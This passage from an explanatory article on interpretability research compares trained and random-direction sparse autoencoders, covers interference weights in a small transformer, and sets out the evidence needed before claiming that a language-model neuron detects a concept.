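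They then trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B but limited what some of them could learn. In the restricted version that scored best, each of the 73,728 directions started random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial value. The table compares the scores of the fully trained and restricted autoencoders.

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
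| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activations from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. However, a cosine of 0.8 leaves more freedom than "nearly random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02, so an autoencoder restricted in this way could still learn a good deal.

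Autoencoders with completely fixed random directions are a cleaner comparison, and most of their scores were clearly lower. They explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts. But in one setting they matched fully trained autoencoders at detecting a concept, and both scored 0.70. That test selects the best of tens of thousands of directions for each concept, and some will fit by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar problem with image models. One common measure hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, but measures that match directions to annotated concepts did distinguish them.

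These results weaken the evidence for learned features, but they don't show that each neuron has one meaning. Some learned directions do recur. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start, its autoencoder also had a direction for Arabic, and its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. Neurons seem to me the better starting point for tracing how a model computes an answer, because they introduce no error and their circuits are equally small. Autoencoders are still useful for finding properties that no single neuron reveals, if researchers test each direction on the model itself.

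### Large weights that do almost nothing

Reading a unit's weights avoids the problem of choosing texts, because the weights are the same for every text, but it can also mislead, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their one-layer transformer has 2.9 million parameters, 256 stream dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They measured how strongly each unit affects each other unit through the stream by taking the dot product of what the first writes and what the second reads, which they call a virtual weight. With so many units sharing 256 dimensions, many virtual weights are nonzero only because directions overlap.

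The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight has little effect because other parts of the model strongly disfavour "utions" wherever "IN" occurs. To measure such effects, Turner and colleagues define a weight's effectiveness as roughly how much the output probabilities change when one removes it. For a weight w from the current token to an output token with probability p, it is the average of

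½w² p(1 − p)

over the positions they examined, counting as zero those where the first token is absent. Suppose one weight of 4 favours a token whose probability is one in a million, and another weight of 1 favours a token whose probability is 20%. When the first token is present, the formula gives 0.000008 nats for the large weight and 0.08 for the small one, which is 10,000 times more. The real weight for "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

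Turner and colleagues measure whether a weight improves predictions separately from its effectiveness, using helpfulness, the average increase in loss when they remove the weight. The weight for "utions" is harmful because it can only take probability away from tokens that do follow "IN". The most effective weights in the model are overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights are a mix of helpful and harmful.

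Large weights are sometimes informative. The researchers also used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. One of its features responds to Chinese text, and that feature's largest output weights favour parts of Chinese characters and are among the most helpful.

A different feature shows how input weights can be misleading. It is strongly active only on line breaks in computer code, but its direct weight from the line-break token is small, and its most negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies most of its input on both line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights keep the feature inactive on the other whitespace. Someone who looked only for large positive weights would not discover what activates it. The same can happen with a neuron, because its input weights are also applied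 to a mixture of the current token and what attention has added.

Many weights remain to be read even after interference is removed. Turner and colleagues turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights by writing out every connection. Deleting the least effective 70% of these raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by under 0.1. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights had a positive average helpfulness, which corresponds to about 158 million in total. Keeping only enough to account for 90% of the total helpfulness would still leave roughly 8 million, nearly three times the original number of parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that different units would allow a shorter description, but they do not know which.

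### Before saying "this neuron detects X"

Different claims about a neuron need different evidence. The table applies Shi and colleagues' six-level scale to the claim that a neuron represents French.

| Level | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Representation | The activation predicts French better than a guess that ignores it |
| Accessibility | A specified kind of decoder reads French from it with a small error |
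| Identification | The proposed direction for French is the one the model uses |
| Substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour |
| Causal use | Changing the activation changes the behaviour through the proposed pathway |
| Faithful mechanism | The explanation predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to |

These levels do not imply one another. For example, a reconstruction may preserve the output while computing it differently. Saying that a neuron "detects French" usually suggests that it responds specifically to French and that the model uses this response, so the claim requires four kinds of checks.

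Testing an interpretation of a neuron requires sampling the full range of its activations, including negative ones in gated models. Bricken and colleagues divided the range into 11 equal intervals and examined examples from each. Weak activations can differ from strong ones even in a good unit. For the Arabic direction, Arabic script accounted for 98% of the strongest activations but only 25% of the weakest. Testing also requires starting from texts that contain the proposed concept and counting how often the unit stays inactive, because examples chosen by activation leave out the cases the unit misses.

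Next, the neuron's input and output weights should fit the proposed explanation. The important inputs are the ones that push the neuron past its threshold on real text, and these may not have the largest weights. The output weights can show what apparently unrelated activations have in common, as they might for the neuron that is active on both years and sums. An output weight matters only if the token or later neuron it affects can plausibly become active in that context.

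An ablation then has to show that the model uses the neuron. Setting the activation to zero is simple, but zero may be an unusual value for that neuron, so it helps to compare the result with that of fixing the activation at its average. The effect should be larger on texts with X than on texts without it. The 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded appeared in every circuit, so someone who studied only French text might have taken them for French neurons. A small effect is hard to interpret, as it was for the largest Pythia model.

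Finally, the explanation has to hold on data not used to find the neuron. Among 459,000 neurons, some will match almost any label on a small dataset. Arora and colleagues checked for this by looking for neurons that track the remainder of a sum after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should not matter when adding decimal numbers. They found none, and the AUROC values stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. This makes it unlikely that the neurons for final digits were chance matches.

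The test data should also include other kinds of text, since they can change what one may claim. There is good evidence that one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to the answer to an addition problem when the sum ends in 7. To call it "the neuron for 7", one would also have to explain why it activates on years and why its positive activations contribute more often when the sum ends in 6.
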